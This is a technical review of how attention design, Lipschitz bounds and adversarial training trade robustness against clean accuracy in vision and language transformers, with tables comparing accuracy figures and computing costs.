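FARE's first attention layer is robust partly because its output hardly depends on the image. Any model can become less sensitive by using less of its input, but its clean accuracy falls if the unused input was useful. The unavoidable loss of accuracy from limiting attention depends on how sharply the task requires attention to react to changes in the input.

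### Switching attention takes a steep slope

Suppose a token has to attend to one token for one input and to a different token for a second input. The two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, and the values of the two attended tokens differ by $v$. The head's output then moves by $v$ while the input moves by $d$. By the definition that Luo and colleagues give, the head's Lipschitz constant is at least

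$$L\ge\frac{v}{d},$$

whatever attention function it uses. If the weights only move from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the output moves by $0.8v$ and the limit is $0.8v/d$.

Dot-product attention can come close to this minimum. To move the weights from 90–10 to 10–90, the difference between the two scores must change by 4.4. If it changes at a constant rate, the steepest slope is $1.1v/d$.

How much clean accuracy a bound sacrifices therefore depends on how subtle the deciding detail is. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 colour values between 0 and 1. If the detail changes each of them by 0.1, $d$ is about 2.8, and switching between values that differ by 20 takes a constant of at least 7.2. If each changes by only 4/255, the constant has to be at least 46. In text the differences are usually larger. Two unrelated word vectors with 768 entries of typical size 1 are about 39 apart, so a head can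 switch between values equally far apart with a constant of about 1.

### Bounded scores limit how sharply a token can attend

Some designs limit the scores as well as the slope. If every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, a token gets the most weight when its own score is $B$ and all the others are $-B$. Among $n$ tokens, its weight is then

$$\frac{e^{B}}{e^{B}+(n-1)e^{-B}}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2B}} .$$

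| Score limit $B$ | Largest weight, 197 tokens | Largest weight, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 18% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One token can receive half of the attention weight only if $B$ is at least $\tfrac12\log(n-1)$, which is 2.6 for the 197 tokens of a ViT (196 patches and the class token) and 5.8 for 100,000 tokens. This minimum grows slowly with length, but a fixed limit that works for images can still prevent a language model from concentrating attention on one word in a long document.

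LipschitzNorm corresponds to $B=1$ and scaled cosine attention with $\tau=12$ to $B=12$, so only LipschitzNorm rules out sharp attention. Tied L2 attention has no lower limit on its scores, but a token cannot give another token more than half of its attention weight. A later layer can restore a 3.6% contribution to its original size by multiplying it by 28, but this also multiplies the contributions of the other 196 tokens and any perturbation they carry.

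ViT-B lost clean accuracy with LipschitzNorm in the SpecFormer experiments. This cap may explain part of the loss, along with the mismatch between LipschitzNorm and the model's pretrained weights.

### Whether a 1-Lipschitz classifier must lose accuracy

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant need not reduce its accuracy. If a classifier $g$ has constant $L$, then $g/L$ has constant 1. Dividing the logits by $L$ changes no predictions, so both networks are equally accurate and equally easy to attack. The boundary between classes can still have any shape, because the limit only restricts how steeply the logits change.

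They prove that if two classes are separated by some minimum distance, a 1-Lipschitz network can classify both without error. To test capacity, they trained such a network on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which require a very intricate decision boundary to memorise, and it reached 99.96% accuracy. They concede that the 1-Lipschitz constraint does restrict regression, where the size of the output matters.

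They attribute the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz classifiers partly to the loss function. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, the usual loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big),$$

where $\tau$, which they call the temperature, is normally 1. The output $f(x)$ of a 1-Lipschitz network can't exceed the distance from $x$ to the boundary. For an image 0.1 from the boundary, a correct prediction therefore has a loss of at least 0.644, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip. Training then gains more from moving the boundary away from easy images than from classifying this one correctly. With $\tau=100$, the loss for the same image can fall to 0.00005.

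The temperature $\tau$ thus sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Béthune and colleagues give an example in which each of two classes has 90% of its points in one cluster and 10% in another. At a low temperature the network treats the small clusters as noise, and at a high one it fits them. As $\tau$ approaches zero, training favours the classifier with the largest average certified radius, where the radius counts as negative for misclassified points. Such a classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap. At the other extreme, among the most accurate classifiers, the one whose output equals the signed distance to the best possible boundary has the largest certified radii.

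With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt later did better with much more data and a larger network, but it falls far short of ordinary classifiers on ImageNet. The theorem guarantees that an accurate 1-Lipschitz classifier exists when the classes are separated, but training may not find one that also does well on new images.

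Some of the trade-off comes from the data. If two images from different classes differ by at most 8/255 in every colour value, the image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both, so no classifier can classify both images correctly and be robust at 4/255.

### What carries over to attention

The rescaling argument applies to the final logits of an image transformer. Dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, but the whole classifier has one because pixel values have a fixed range and normalisation includes a small positive $\varepsilon$. Dividing the logits by this constant makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz without making it more robust. Similarly, dividing the logits of Newhouse and colleagues' language model by its bound of $10^{264}$ would make it provably 1-Lipschitz but would not change its accuracy or certified radii.

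An attention head inside the network is more like a regression model than a classifier, because later layers use the size of its output. Dividing that output by 10 shrinks it relative to the token that the residual connection adds, which changes what the network computes. Dividing the scores flattens the attention weights. The $v/d$ limit therefore applies in full to a head whose inputs and values have a fixed size.

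Capping each layer is also stricter than capping the whole network. If one layer amplifies a change tenfold and the next shrinks it tenfold, their combined constant is 1, but a limit of 1 on each layer rules out the first.

The point about the loss function also applies to language models, and may matter even more there. To give the right word a probability of 90% when 49,999 other words share the rest equally, a model must make its logit 13 higher than theirs. A network with a low constant may be unable to produce such a gap, even if it ranks the words correctly. The bound alone may therefore not explain results like the 21.2% accuracy of the language model with a bound of 10, and testing several temperatures would help to check this.

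### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training leaves the attention function unchanged and has raised robust accuracy on ImageNet far more than any attention design covered so far. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter ViT on ImageNet and about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The table compares this model with earlier ones under AutoAttack at 4/255. Training compute is relative to Swin-L, the previous best.

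| Model | Training images | Training compute | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 76.6 | 53.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 1 | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 1 | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet and web images | 10 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | ImageNet and web images | 16 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

ViT-g also had 70.4% accuracy under attacks of Euclidean length up to 2, although it was trained only against per-pixel limits. The best LipNeXt model certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a length of 1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows how much accuracy a user gives up for a proof of robustness.

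*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists higher figures for Swin-L than the table does, 79.7% clean and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Its figures come from 1,000 images and the table's from 5,000, so chance may account for much of the difference. A Swin-L modified with MeanSparse, which adds a sparsifying step to a trained network, reaches 62.1% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that step might lower this figure. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench reports that such an attack lowered another MeanSparse model from 75.3% to 73.1%, below the 73.7% of the network it was built on.

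Wang and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training by using small images and weak attacks for most of the run. ViT-g saw 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels with two-step attacks, then about 45 million at higher resolutions with three-step attacks. They estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. In a test with ViT-B, training mostly on 112 × 112 images cut compute to a quarter and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points.

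More data and compute improved clean and robust accuracy together. Going from ViT-B trained on ImageNet to ViT-H trained on the web images took about 53 times the compute and raised clean accuracy from 73.4% to 83.3% and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 53.0% to 68.2%. A larger model alone wasn't enough, since ViT-H was slightly less robust than the smaller ViT-L when both were trained only on ImageNet. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern in smaller experiments, where more training data or a clearer signal in the images reduced both clean and robust error.

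For a fixed model and dataset, robustness still trades off against clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used three attack steps instead of one in the final stage, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.6% to 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Attention doesn't appear to be an obstacle to robustness at this scale. ConvNeXt-B did slightly better than ViT-B when both were trained on ImageNet alone. With 400 million web images added to the training data, ViT-L reached 80.5% accuracy on clean images and 62.2% under PGD attack, compared with 77.9% and 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L.

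### The clean accuracy that adversarial training costs

An adversarially trained model's clean accuracy means little without an ordinary model to compare it with. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
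|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the change in clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. This comparison is the most reliable because every model has an ordinary version with the same architecture. Only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have one, and their mean loss is 14.0 points. The ordinary ImageNet models from one of the main collections were trained with their original recipe, although a better one was available, so the true loss may be larger.

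*VanillaBench* doesn't include the models of Wang and colleagues. Its best ordinary ImageNet model reaches 91.0%, about 7 points above their ViT-g, but the two differ in much more than adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a closer comparison because it trained three sizes of XCiT, a transformer in which features, rather than patches, attend to one another, both with and without attacks. The ordinary versions reached 80.4% to 82.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered that by about 10 points.

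ImageNet accuracy alone can understate how much clean accuracy a robust model loses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarially trained a CLIP model from scratch on web images, then used it to classify photographs without further training. On ImageNet it reached 74.8%, close to the 76.6% of an ordinary CLIP model from OpenAI. Under perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0%, while the ordinary model's fell to zero. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, however, its clean accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for the OpenAI model. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, because another ordinary CLIP model, trained on a different set of web images, scored only 46.5%. On drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the robust model did slightly better than OpenAI's.

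### What an attention change adds to adversarial training

A new attention design or penalty is best judged by whether it improves an adversarially trained model. SpecFormer raised the accuracy of such models under AutoAttack by only 0.5 points on average, on three datasets much smaller than ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' ViT-L gained more, 1.1 points under PGD, when a larger training set replaced ImageNet at the same compute. In text, ProTransformer added about 15 points to the accuracy of an adversarially trained BERT under TextFooler, so changing attention may help more against word swaps than against small pixel changes.

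Penalties used alone can lose little clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained, but that ratio is of little use if the penalty can't raise robustness much further. On Imagenette, Yudin and colleagues report that one setting of JaSMin lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 3.8 under AutoAttack at 2/255, or about four points gained for each point lost. The model still classified only 10.6% of attacked images correctly. The adversarially trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues lost 10 points of clean accuracy and gained 35 under attack, or about 3.4 for each point lost, against attacks twice as large.

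### Computing costs compared

The computation and memory a method requires depend partly on whether it works with fused attention code. Simple implementations write the full $N\times N$ table of attention weights to memory. For 100,000 tokens, one head's table has 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fused code avoids storing the table by computing scores, softmax and average in small blocks and discarding each block's weights. It works unchanged only if the method doesn't have to read or alter the weights.

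In the table, $N$ is the number of tokens, $D$ is the length of each token and $H$ is the number of heads. The figure for ART is a reported running time. The other entries are counts of arithmetic operations or follow from the formulas.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work per prediction | Extra memory | Fused attention code | Converting a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $k$ attack steps | $k+1$ times the usual work | None | Little | Works | By fine-tuning |
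| SpecFormer | About $D^2$ per layer and step | None | Two vectors per matrix | Works | By fine-tuning |
| JaSMin | About $HN^2$ per layer and image | None | Little, if the weights are already stored | Must also return the largest weights | By fine-tuning |
| ART | About 1% more time | None | Unclear | Unclear | By fine-tuning |
| Soft cap on weights | Four matrix products per weight matrix | None | Temporary copies | Works | Needs retraining |
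| Tied L2 attention | Small | Small | One more entry per query and key | Works with longer vectors | Needs retraining |
| LipschitzNorm | One pass over queries, keys and values | The same | Little | Works with rescaled queries | Needs retraining |
| Scaled cosine attention | Normalising queries, keys and values | The same | Little | Works | Needs retraining |
| ProTransformer, 3 steps | None | At least three times the attention work on top | The weights, or time to recompute them | Needs its own version | Without training |
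| Randomised smoothing | Often training on noisy inputs | Thousands of runs for a certificate | Little | Works | Without changing the model |

Each attack step in adversarial training needs a forward and a backward pass, and updating the model's weights needs one more of each. Training with three attack steps therefore takes about four times the usual computation. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole, and *Double Visual Defense* says adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the compute.

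Fine-tuning an existing model takes less computation than training one from scratch, but it can still take a lot. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) started its larger runs from ordinary pretrained weights and still trained for 50 to 300 epochs. Fine-tuning can also produce a less robust model. The fine-tuned CLIP models FARE and TeCoA correctly classified 35.4% and 42.5% of ImageNet images under perturbations of 4/255, compared with 60.0% for the model trained adversarially from scratch, which was also larger.

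Both attention penalties, JaSMin and SpecFormer, add little computation. JaSMin takes more operations than SpecFormer at normal batch sizes, according to the formulas Yudin and colleagues give, although they expect it to be faster on images because images have few tokens. In ViT-B, JaSMin takes about 0.47 million operations per layer for each image, and SpecFormer about 0.59 million per layer for the whole batch, so with 64 images JaSMin takes about 50 times as many. The formulas omit constant factors, so actual timings could differ. By the same formulas, JaSMin's share of the total work grows with sequence length, from 0.3% at 197 tokens towards a limit of 1.6%, whereas Yudin and colleagues expect it to shrink.

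The soft cap of Newhouse and colleagues also adds little computation per step. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and a batch of 393,000 tokens, its four matrix products add about 0.3% to the computation needed to train that matrix. The larger drawback is that their capped model needed four times as much text to match the ordinary one.

L2 attention can use existing fused code after a small change to its vectors. Without the term that softmax ignores, its score is, apart from the usual scaling, an ordinary dot product of longer vectors:

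$$2q_i\cdot k_j-\|k_j\|^2=(2q_i,\,1)\cdot(k_j,\,-\|k_j\|^2).$$

LipschitzNorm also works with fused attention code, because one can divide the queries by its divisor beforehand. But it is awkward for a language model that generates one word at a time. The divisor depends on all the queries, keys and values, so each new word can change the attention weights of every earlier one.

The amount of computation ProTransformer needs per prediction depends heavily on the number of tokens. Each of its three steps compares every output with every value, which takes at least as much arithmetic as the original attention. In ViT-B, computing the attention scores and averages is only about 4% of a layer's work, so the three steps add about 12%. With 100,000 tokens and the same width, that share rises to about 96%, so the three steps make the layer's total work almost four times as large.
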